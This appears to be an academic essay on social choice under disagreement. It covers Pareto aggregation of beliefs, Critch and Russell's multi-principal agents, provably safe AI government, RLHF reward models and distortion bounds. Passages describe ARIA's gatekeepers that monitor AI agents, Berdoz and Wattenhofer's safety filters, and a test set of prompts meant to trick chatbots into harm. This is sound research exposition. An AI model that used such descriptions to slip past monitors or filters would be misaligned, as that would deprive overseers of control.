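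Pivato and Tchouante use ordinary uncertainty instead of a coin to produce chances that people with different beliefs nearly agree on. Suppose the village will plant an orchard if a chosen decimal digit of next month's rainfall in millimetres is even, and build a landing stage if it is odd. Ines and Jonas may disagree about the first digits, but the later the digit, the closer both come to giving it a 50 per cent chance of being even, provided their beliefs are spread smoothly over the possible amounts. Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people agree about the odds in roulette without knowing exactly how the ball moves. The village can also produce chances of 10, 20 or 30 per cent by grouping the ten digits differently.

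Pivato and Tchouante's first axiom applies only to such plans. If everyone comes to prefer one plan to another as the digit moves further along, society must not come to prefer the other. They prove that the axiom holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, though some weights may be zero. If society's utility were not such a sum, there would be two lotteries that everyone ranked one way and society the other, and the digits could reproduce both. The axiom places no restriction on society's beliefs. It also avoids the problem of complementary ignorance, because someone who learns that the month will be wet still gives a distant digit the same chance of being even.

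A second, independent axiom about beliefs covers acts that can lead to only two outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way. If everyone prefers one such act to another, society must prefer it too. When each person holds a single forecast, this makes society's forecast a weighted arithmetic average of theirs. The axiom applies to the leak, since the only outcomes are a repaired dam and a leaking one, and it requires society to send the masons. This is a good reason to adopt the first axiom without the second, as Pivato and Tchouante's approach allows.

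### People who hold a range of forecasts

Many people cannot put a single number on the chance of rain, so economists often represent their beliefs by a set of probabilities. Ines, for example, might consider anything from 10 to 40 per cent plausible. She judges one act at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in that range, and she leaves the two unranked if neither passes this test.

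Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that when such people, whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities, have linearly independent utilities, the ordinary Pareto principle lets society use only probabilities that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible. If Jonas's range is 30 to 90 per cent and the other person's goes up to 40, society can use anything from 30 to 40 and give both people weight. If Jonas's range is 50 to 90, the two ranges don't overlap, so society must give one person no weight.

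This apparent improvement on Mongin's theorem, which required identical beliefs, depends on treating every plausible probability forecast alike. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows degrees of plausibility. Each person assigns a number c(p) to every forecast p, zero for the most plausible forecasts and higher for the rest. She judges act f at least as good as act g if, under every p, f's expected utility plus c(p) is at least g's expected utility. An implausible forecast therefore counts against f only if f does much worse than g under it.

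Under the Pareto principle, society's number for each forecast must be at least as high as each person's number multiplied by that person's weight. Society must also give zero to some forecast, so everyone with a positive weight must give that forecast zero too, which means they all consider it among the most plausible. If Ines considers 40 per cent the single most plausible forecast and Jonas considers 41 per cent the single most plausible, society must give one of them zero weight, even if each takes the other's figure seriously.

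Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, considers a planner who suspects that everyone's beliefs are distorted, such as a policymaker who has to regulate AI while experts disagree about whether it will improve medicine, eliminate jobs or cause human extinction. The planner wants policies that hold up even if the experts' models are wrong, and she respects unanimity only when people's tastes agree. Mudekereza proves that she will count everyone's utility but adopt one person's belief, never a mixture, because she regards a mixture as a statistical artefact. For example, the average of two hydrologists' models may describe a river that neither of them believes in. A different Pareto condition allows her to combine beliefs, but only if people's tastes differ and some of them share at least one belief.

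People who reserve judgement also provide information. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) studies a principle that uses it: if nobody judges X at least as good as Y, society must not do so either. In the paper's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in state A, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in state B. Both consider any probability of state A from 20 to 80 per cent plausible.

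At 80 per cent the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−70) = 10 to Ann, so she won't judge the status quo at least as good. Bob won't either, because the reform is worth 10 to him at 20 per cent. Under the principle, society therefore may not judge the status quo at least as good. Yet the two utilities add up to −40 in both states, so a society that counts Ann and Bob equally should prefer the status quo under every forecast. The agreement is again spurious, because Ann and Bob rely on different parts of the same set of beliefs. Under this principle, society can count more than one person's utility only if those people all hold the same single forecast.

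Kurata and Nakamura repair the principle by applying it only where tastes agree. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, while Ann puts the probability of state A at 60 to 80 per cent and Bob puts it at 20 to 30. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. An earlier rule from Danan and colleagues would let society adopt the single figure of 80 per cent and choose the reform. Under the repaired principle, society must keep at least one weighted average of every pair made up of one forecast from Ann and one from Bob. If the pair is 60 and 30 per cent, society must keep some figure between them, and the reform is worse than the status quo at any such figure. The principle also stops society from discarding a forecast that everyone finds plausible.

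*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) shows that the same approach works when people know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. Each person has a set of utility functions. For every combination of one function from each person, society's set must include a function that is essentially a weighted sum of them.

### Beliefs limited by the cost of information

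None of these conditions depends on how people formed their forecasts, although the leak shows why that matters. *Belief Aggregation Under Costly Information* (Mudekereza, 2026) models this process. Each person has an initial belief and can pay for information that changes it, up to a budget. The beliefs that a person can reach within the budget form a region around the initial one. The planner accepts only beliefs that lie in everyone's region.

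If these regions overlap at a single point, that point is the group's belief, and its position depends on how the cost of moving away from the initial belief is measured. The group's belief can be a geometric average under a standard model of information costs, or an arithmetic average if the cost is the penalty that a scoring rule for forecasts would impose. On this account, neither average is correct for every group. But a planner would need to know a lot about how people gather information. The method also gives no group belief when the regions do not overlap, though Mudekereza assumes that they do.

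### The shared list of states

All of these proposals about beliefs assume that everyone assigns probabilities to the same list of possible states. Mongin and Pivato, Nakamura and Mudekereza (in both papers) use a finite list. Kurata and Nakamura also use one in their work on beliefs. Their paper on uncertain tastes has no states but assumes a shared finite list of outcomes with known probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues need events that can be divided without end for the restricted condition. Pivato and Tchouante need an uncountably infinite list. People in their model may disagree completely about which states are possible, but the states are still on one list. Billot and Qu also work with common states. No-betting dominance needs a common list because people cannot share a belief about states that only some of them have in mind. An average of forecasts needs one because it combines probabilities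 state by state.

People with different world models may have no such list. Suppose Jonas gives the collapse of the dam an 8 per cent chance and Ines has never thought of it. A system that records her silence as zero would get 4 per cent from an arithmetic average and zero from a geometric one, and updating by Bayes' rule could never raise a zero, whatever the later evidence. The system would also be recording the same number that Ines gave the west wall after inspecting it, although here she has inspected nothing.

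The level of detail in the list of possibilities also affects the result. If the village lists only "wall" and "gate" as places for the leak, Ines and Jonas both report 75 and 25 per cent, and the geometric average gives the gate 25 per cent. If the list separates the east wall from the west, the geometric average gives the gate 100 per cent, though their evidence is the same. An arithmetic average gives the gate 25 per cent in both cases, but only because it doesn't reflect what the inspections found. Someone therefore has to choose the list before applying any of these rules, and has to ask Ines about the collapse of the dam before her forecast can include it.

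## AI agents designed to act for several people

An AI agent that acts for several people needs a world model to predict the results of its actions. If the people have different world models, the agent's designers can have it judge each person's interests by that person's own model, or give it a single model for judging everyone's interests.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) asked how an agent should behave if it keeps everyone's model. Their examples were a team that shares office software, a family that shares robots, and two countries that could build one powerful AI system together instead of racing to build one each. An agent's principals are the people or bodies it acts for. Two countries will share an agent only if both expect to gain, so Critch and Russell looked for policies that principals would find attractive in advance. A policy specifies the agent's action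 after every possible series of observations. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs.

### A robot that divides a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, the whole cake 30, and no cake 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each knows what the other believes.

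If the robot always shares the cake, each of them gets 20. It could instead give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

A robot that gives fixed weights to their interests cannot carry out the bet. Suppose it sees the cake and then adds r times Alice's utility to 1 − r times Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and sharing it scores 20. The robot therefore gives the cake to Alice if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and shares it in between, whatever the cake's colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two choices tie, but Critch and Russell checked that breaking the tie by colour doesn't help, since either Alice or Bob would still expect a utility of at most 20. To settle the bet, the robot has to change the weights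 after it sees the colour.

### The weight-shifting theorem

According to Critch and Russell's theorem, a Pareto-optimal agent multiplies each principal's weight by the probability which that principal gave to what the agent has observed. At every point it chooses the action a that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁(a) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(a),

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁(o) is the probability that principal 1's world model gives to everything the agent has observed so far, given what the agent did. E₁(a) is the utility that principal 1, having seen the same observations, would expect from the action. The theorem extends to any number of principals, and its proof has three steps:

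1. Every policy gives the two principals a pair of expected utilities. The agent can also pick between policies at random, so the possible pairs form a shape without dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁ times the first number plus w₂ times the second, for some starting weights.
2. The same weighted sum is the expected utility of a single decision-maker in an invented world. In that world, a hidden coin decides at the start whether principal 1's world model and utilities both apply, or principal 2's do. The coin picks principal 1 with probability w₁ and principal 2 with probability w₂.
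3. The decision-maker learns about the coin from observations. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two sides become w₁P₁(o) to w₂P₂(o), and these are the new weights.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's to 9:1. Alice now has 90 per cent of the total weight, so she gets the whole cake. If both principals had the same world model, every observation would multiply their weights by the same number, and the agent would keep the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

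Mongin's impossibility theorem does not apply here, because the agent's utility depends on both the outcome and the coin. Critch (2017) called the coin a fiction in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work. The coin links facts to values, so that either the world works as Alice thinks and the agent ought to satisfy Alice, or it works as Bob thinks and the agent ought to satisfy Bob. Many people would say this confuses categories, but Critch suggested that someone who reasons roughly this way may feel that they are finding answers to moral questions by observing the world.

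Whether the robot bets depends on how strongly Alice and Bob disagree. Suppose they each give their favoured colour a probability p, and their starting weights are equal. If the cake is red, Alice then has a share p of the total weight. Giving her the whole cake scores 30p and sharing scores 20, so the robot bets only if p is more than 2/3. Alice and Bob would agree to this rule in advance, since the bet is worth 30p to each of them. At 60 per cent the bet is worth only 18, so the robot shares the cake.

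### What the bet costs

Whatever the colour, the bet leaves one person with 30 and the other with nothing, for a total of 30, while sharing gives a total of 40. Their agreement to bet is spurious unanimity. It fails the no-betting condition because no single probability of red would make both prefer the bet, since Alice needs one above 2/3 and Bob needs one below 1/3.

Leaving the bet out of the robot would not necessarily prevent it, because Alice and Bob could still bet their halves against each other. Two countries that don't share an agent may end up in an arms race. Critch and Russell expect everyone to lose such a race, because each side has less time to make its system safe. An agent that settles a few wasteful bets would do much less harm. This argument for accepting the bets is much weaker for a system that governs people who never agreed to its terms.

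The loss may also grow over time, because every new observation changes the weights. Suppose an agent runs the reservoir for Ines and Jonas with equal starting weights. Ines is certain that any week has a 40 per cent chance of being wet, and Jonas is certain the chance is 60 per cent. Each wet week multiplies the ratio of Jonas's weight to Ines's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each dry week divides it by 1.5. After a year with 31 wet weeks and 21 dry ones, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, so Jonas's interests count about 58 times as much as hers. Ines would lose much less if her world model let her learn from the wet weeks, because she would get better at predicting them.

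Ines loses influence although her crop matters to her as much as before. The predictions that change people's influence may also be irrelevant to the decision, as the colour of the cake is. Mongin and Pivato's doubt about giving more weight to people who forecast well applies here too.

### Knowing what the other principal believes

Critch and Russell assume that the principals' priors are common knowledge when they create the agent, and that neither wants to revise their beliefs after learning the other's. They call this assumption critical. By Aumann's theorem, principals who still disagree under this assumption must have started from different priors.

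People often disagree because they have seen different evidence. If Alice knows that Bob has looked into the bakery, his confidence is evidence for her, and she should change her forecast instead of betting. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows, but leaves open how an agent could arrange the trade.

The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal, as Critch points out, though Bob would never agree to it. The principals have to bargain over the weights, and each will compare the offer with what they could get alone.

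### Negotiable reinforcement learning

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) named the approach in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and built a simple agent to observe its behaviour. The agent crosses a frozen lake, represented by a grid of squares. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five takes the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose. The researchers supply both models of how moves work, so the agent does not learn them by trial and error, despite the word "learning" in the approach's name.

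In a world where every move succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the second principal's weight by 0.8 and left the first principal's unchanged. After eight successes, the ratio of the second principal's weight to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent, of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world with slippery ice, the first move failed. The first principal had given failure a probability of zero, so that principal lost all weight and the agent went to goal 2.

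Desai and colleagues were concerned that a principal who is losing might end the cooperation, so they estimated how each loser would rate the agent's prospects at each position. They ran 100 simulations from each one, in a world that worked as the loser believed. The second principal would have expected success until the agent changed direction, when the estimate fell sharply. The first would have given up hope after the one failed move. The experiment could not test whether real people would quit at these moments, because its principals were only models and goals. The theorem does not cover principals who can quit or interfere, and Critch and Russell left continuing control by the principals to later research.

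NeurIPS published the three reviews of the paper, which appeared at its 2018 conference. One reviewer expected that people would often choose a fair arrangement over a Pareto-optimal one that favoured somebody else. This reviewer also doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough for the agent to use. Another reviewer thought the design removed the problem of cheating, because a principal gains by supplying a world model that predicts well.

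The cake example does not support that hope. Suppose Bob reports his beliefs honestly and Alice claims to be only 50 per cent sure of red. If the cake is red, their weights end up in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, so Alice has 83 per cent of the total and still gets the whole cake. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which gives Bob 64 per cent. He needs two thirds to get the whole cake, so the robot shares it. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, more than the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than he would get if the robot always shared. Anyone who already knew Alice's prior would recognise her claim as false, but would also have no need to ask her for it. Critch listed honest reporting among the problems still to solve.

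### An AI agent that governs

An agent with a single world model does not have to settle bets between people whose beliefs differ. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) consider such an agent, which might set tax rates and public spending. They want a guarantee of safety before the agent starts work, because a good record would not rule out a disastrous decision later.

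In their model, each of N people has a utility for every possible state of society. The agent combines these with a power mean,

W(s) = [(u₁(s)^q + … + u_N(s)^q) / N]^(1/q),

where uᵢ(s) is person i's utility in state s, and the number q determines how much the agent favours people who are worse off. Suppose one state gives Ines 2 and Jonas 8, and another gives them 4 each. If q is 1, W is the ordinary average, and the unequal state wins by 5 to 4. If q is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and the two states tie at 4. As q falls towards minus infinity, W approaches the utility of the worst-off person, so the equal state wins by 4 to 2. The choice of q depends on how far people's utilities can be compared, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer treat as a philosophical question outside their paper.

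They call an agent aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise expected welfare over the whole future. Each period counts for γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. No real agent could plan perfectly, so they also define a weaker standard with two tolerances, δ and ε. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, in any given state, its expected future welfare has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being within ε of the best that any policy could achieve.

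Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such policies exist by constructing one. For each available action, the agent uses its world model to sample possible next states. It asks a random group of people how good each state would be for them, then does the same for states several steps ahead. It takes the action with the highest estimated welfare. The size of the group depends on q. If welfare means the utility of the worst-off person, a sample of half the population has a 50 per cent chance of leaving that person out.

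In this design, people judge only states, and the agent works out which actions lead to them. Someone who thinks a tax cut will cause inflation and someone who thinks it won't may judge a high-inflation state the same way. This is the ex post approach to social choice, and it avoids the waste in the cake example. With q equal to 1, the agent would share the cake whatever its world model predicted about the colour.

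### How accurate the single model must be

The guarantee holds if the agent's world model is close enough to the true probabilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For every state and every action, it has to be less than

ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8R²),

where R is the range of individual utilities. Suppose R is 10 and γ is 0.9, so that future welfare can vary by 100 points, and suppose we accept a loss of 10 points. The limit is then 0.000000125. If the true chance of a flood is 50 per cent, the model has to put it between about 49.975 and 50.025 per cent.

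The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model might still lead to good decisions, but the guarantee would no longer cover them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer think such policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions. They add that nobody can measure a model's accuracy exactly without knowing the true probabilities, and propose a cautious estimate instead. But people with different world models will also disagree about how accurate the agent's model is, and the theorem cannot settle that disagreement. If the agent's model gives heavy rain a 15 per cent chance, Ines, who says 10, will think it nearly right, and Jonas, who says 90, will think it dangerously wrong.

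Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore also define a weaker standard. A policy is "safe" if, with high probability, every action it takes leaves it possible to achieve a chosen minimum of expected future welfare. They show how to make any agent safe, even one whose workings nobody understands, by allowing only actions whose estimated value exceeds this minimum by a sufficient margin.

The margin also depends on the accuracy of the world model. With the numbers above, if the model's worst error is to estimate a 50 per cent chance as 51 per cent, the margin must be at least 20 points. If its worst error is to estimate a 50 per cent chance as 55 per cent, the margin must be at least 100 points, which is the whole range of future welfare, so the filter blocks every action and the agent stops operating. At the reservoir, the gates would then stay as they are, which may itself cause a flood.

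Berdoz and Wattenhofer also acknowledge assuming that people can observe and evaluate entire social states. Few people could read a complete description of an economy and say how good that economy would be for them. Their ratings may also depend on what they expect to happen next. Jonas might give a full reservoir a low rating because he expects it to overflow next month. The agent would then count the flood twice, once through his rating, which relies on his forecast, and once when it simulates next month with its own forecast.

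The model also assumes that the members of society and their preferences never change. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that this assumption can be challenged, but say it is unclear how to model changing preferences, let alone include them in the guarantee.

### Safety specifications and a formal world model

The British research funding agency ARIA is trying to make a related idea practical. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a £59 million programme to build "gatekeepers" that monitor other AI agents in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare. A gatekeeper would use a mathematical world model of its field and a safety specification (a formal statement of what must or must not happen) to produce a quantitative guarantee that an agent's plan is safe.

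The programme plans tools to help experts in each field build and refine both the world model and the specification. It also plans processes for wider groups of stakeholders to deliberate about specifications and acceptable levels of risk, but not about the world model. ARIA offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work on the social side, starting in March 2025. It asked for ways to bargain over "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". Its list of open problems does not include disagreement among stakeholders about the world model.

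People can agree on a specification and still disagree about which plans satisfy it. Suppose Ines and Jonas accept a rule that the chance of a flood and the chance of a failed crop must both stay below 15 per cent. Holding the water causes a flood if heavy rain comes, and releasing it ruins the crop if the month is dry. If the chance of heavy rain is 10 per cent, as Ines forecasts, only holding the water meets the rule. If it is 90 per cent, as Jonas forecasts, only releasing it does. The gatekeeper's decision therefore depends on whose forecast the experts put into the world model. ARIA wants models that represent uncertainty, but a gatekeeper that required a plan to pass under both forecasts would reject both plans.

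ARIA chose six teams, whose subjects include AI that follows the law, formal models of society, and infrastructure for deliberation. A project led by the computer scientist Markus Brill applies social choice theory to people's safety preferences. It supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on which options a society should permit, leaving the choice among them for later. Each voter gives every option a utility and marks the ones she finds acceptable. A voting rule can then permit all, some or none of the options.

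Dong and colleagues want to exclude options that have too little support, that place a disproportionate burden on a minority, or that are clearly worse than an available alternative. To protect minorities, they adapt a rule that lets a group veto a share of the options proportional to its size. Suppose ten villagers consider ten settings for the gates, and three who live by the river all find one setting unacceptable. Under the basic rule, the three can block it if they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the settings to it. A second rule, the approval-weighted veto core, compares the number of objectors with the number of people who approve of the setting. If the other seven all approve, the three can block it by all preferring more than 57 per cent (1 − 3/7) of the settings to it. This rule also ensures that at least half the voters approve of every permitted option.

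Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets. One contained 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. The basic veto rule permitted an answer without majority approval in 52 of these cases. In 50 cases, a simple majority threshold permitted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the basic veto rule. The approval-weighted rule permitted neither kind of answer in any of the 319 cases.

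The voters in this framework do not report their beliefs. This may matter little if the options are finished texts, because people can read what they are judging. If the options are actions, each person's utilities and approvals already include a forecast of what those actions would do. Three villagers who wrongly expect a storm can then block a setting as effectively as three whose homes that setting would endanger.

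The principle about clearly worse options can also strengthen an agreement that rests on conflicting forecasts. If at least one option has every voter's approval, the principle excludes all options that don't. In the earlier case, Ines and Jonas both vote for a release based on conflicting forecasts. Each values the release at 6.8 or more and holding the water at 6.4. If both approve only of options they value above 6.5, the principle permits the release and forbids holding the water, even if holding it would serve them better.

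## A language model trained on annotators who disagree

The agents in the last section work from utilities, forecasts or approvals that people supply. Developers of language models usually collect less. They show an annotator two answers to the same question and record which one she prefers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets from such records to a trained model:

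1. A model that can already follow instructions writes several answers to each question, and annotators choose between pairs of them.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

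The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, and there are no other answers, A's score comes out about 0.41 higher.

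The third step can turn a small gap into a large one. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(kr), where k is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time when k is 1, in line with the annotators, and 98 per cent of the time when k is 10.

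A single set of scores describes one person who sometimes makes mistakes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user, since the 40 per cent who chose B may really have preferred it. Such disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers and disagreed on about 39 per cent of them, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the same annotator may score the same answer very differently on two occasions, so carelessness explains some of the disagreement, but much of it has other causes.

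### The Borda count inside the reward model

Fitting one set of scores to people who disagree amounts to holding an election among the answers. If comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score, the answer with the highest Borda score wins. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count from the opening section divided by the maximum possible points. In that section's example with 23 voters, C won with 25 of a possible 46 points, so a random voter preferred it to a random rival 54 per cent of the time. The figures for B and A were 52 and 43 per cent.

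Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for a single question. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) be the Bradley–Terry curve.

1. The fitted scores minimise a loss, the average of −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over randomly drawn pairs of answers.
2. If we raise the score of one answer y slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the average, over all z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). At the minimum this average must be zero.
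3. The average of P(y, z) over all z is y's Borda score, so Borda(y) equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all z.
4. Once the scores are fitted, that average is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. One answer therefore scores higher than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

The reward model thus correctly predicts each answer's average win rate, though it may be wrong about particular pairs. For example, if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences.

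Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to a 1929 article by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They also pointed out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count that RLHF inherits. An annotator who wants A to win but fears B will beat it has a reason to claim she prefers even bad answers to B.

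RLHF also shares the Borda count's failure of independence. Suppose again that 60 per cent prefer A to B, and that a clumsy paraphrase of B is added, which everyone ranks just below B. A still beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. But B beats A 40 per cent of the time and the paraphrase every time, so it averages 70 per cent and scores higher than A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, fix it by giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but someone must then decide which answers count as close.

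A real reward model can't score each answer independently, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Ge and colleagues proved that this constraint can make a reward model violate even the Pareto principle. Suppose the model's only feature is length, and every annotator likes an answer of 110 words best, one of 100 words next, and one of 500 words least. In training, the two comparisons with the 500-word answer outweigh the third, so the model learns to score shorter answers higher and puts the 100-word answer above the 110-word one that everyone prefers. The theorem covers a wide family of training losses and reward models that add up weighted features, and Hollender and Kraiczy extended it to richer models. This failure can override sound agreement as well as the spurious kind that the duel gave a reason to set aside.

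### Slight and strong preferences

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators slightly prefer answer A, valuing it at 1 and answer B at 0. The other 40 per cent strongly prefer B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although its average utility is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a realistic example in which a company trains a chatbot for students applying to American colleges. Most of these students come from well-off families, and most say, when asked, that they don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out. This saves the majority a little reading, but poorer students may miss out on the money they need for college.

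In their terms, family income is hidden context, meaning information that affects the annotator's choice but does not reach the reward model. Its sources include circumstances that only the annotator can see, annotators with different preferences, data that mixes different instructions, and irrational choices. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by average utility. Otherwise it may not, and they proved that no other method is guaranteed to either. However many comparisons a method receives, it gets this ranking wrong for some population.

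Annotators' mistakes can provide some of the missing information. Suppose annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities as the scores. The people who slightly prefer A then pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while B's supporters almost never choose A by mistake. A wins just 44 per cent of the comparisons, so B gets the higher score. A would win only if its supporters picked it more than five times in six.

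Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each annotator had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. One version of their model, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13 per cent of the time, and its accuracy about helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The range shows that annotators disagree about an answer but doesn't explain why they disagree.

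### How much welfare the comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, a measure from social choice theory. Distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, where the number β sets how reliably they pick the better answer. If β is 10, a person picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time when it is better by 0.1, and almost always when it is better by 1.

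When each user supplies one comparison, the distortion of every possible method is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 5 when β is 10. The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose 1 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at about 0.002. Each pair of answers then splits the users 50–50, so nothing in the data singles out the special answer, although its average utility is five times as high. With many answers to choose from, any method will probably miss it.

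RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without the penalty for drifting, its distortion can reach roughly β when β is large, and the best upper bound Gölz and colleagues proved is about β²/4. Nash learning from human feedback matches the minimum. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half the time against any rival policy's. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy picks among the answers at random. But it is optimal only in the sense that no method has a better worst case, and in the example where 60 per cent firmly choose A, it also gives A every time.

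With the penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Let β be 10 again, and suppose one user in 1,000 values answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. If c appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as a or b, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how they do against c. Against c, b wins about ten times in 10,000 and a about six, so b scores higher. If the starting model almost never writes c, the penalty keeps c rare, and training settles on b. The average utility is then 0.001, compared with 0.1 for a. This requires comparisons that differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons match what the starting model writes.

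Recent work tries to protect each group, not only the average. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that answers differently depending on the user's group. It matches Gölz and colleagues' minimum distortion for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. When a group's members have similar preferences and the same favourite answer, the distortion approaches 1, the value at which there is no loss. Other researchers collect more information from each person. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under certain conditions, to identify the types of people in a population, and the time an annotator takes to choose can indicate how strongly she feels.

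### One split, two kinds of disagreement

All of this work asks how well a policy serves people's preferences between answers. Those preferences may contain mistakes about the world. Suppose someone with a bad back asks a chatbot what to do, and annotators compare an answer that recommends an operation with one that recommends exercises. A successful operation is worth 10 and a failed one 0 to everybody. Exercises bring partial relief for certain. Here are two groups of annotators who could produce the same data:

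| Annotators | Expected success rate | Operation | Exercises | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree on facts: 60% | 80% | 8 | 6 | Operation |
| Disagree on facts: 40% | 50% | 5 | 6 | Exercises |
| Differ in aims: 60% | 70% | 7 | 5 | Operation |
| Differ in aims: 40% | 70% | 7 | 8 | Exercises |

Either way, 60 per cent prefer the operation by 2 points and 40 per cent prefer exercises by 1 point. The labels are identical, and so is anything that depends only on strength of preference, such as the rate of mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues' ranges of scores would also be the same. Differing factual beliefs fit their definition of hidden context, although their paper doesn't list such beliefs as a source of it.

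The annotators who disagree on the facts need evidence about the success rate. They all value partial relief at 6, so they should all choose the operation if its success rate is above 60 per cent and exercises if it is below. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the reward model favours the operation even though it is worse for all of them. The annotators who differ in aims may already have the facts right, so more evidence might not make them agree. They need a compromise or an answer suited to each person. Recommending the operation to everyone is worth 7 on average and recommending exercises is worth 6.2, but giving each annotator the answer she prefers is worth 7.4.

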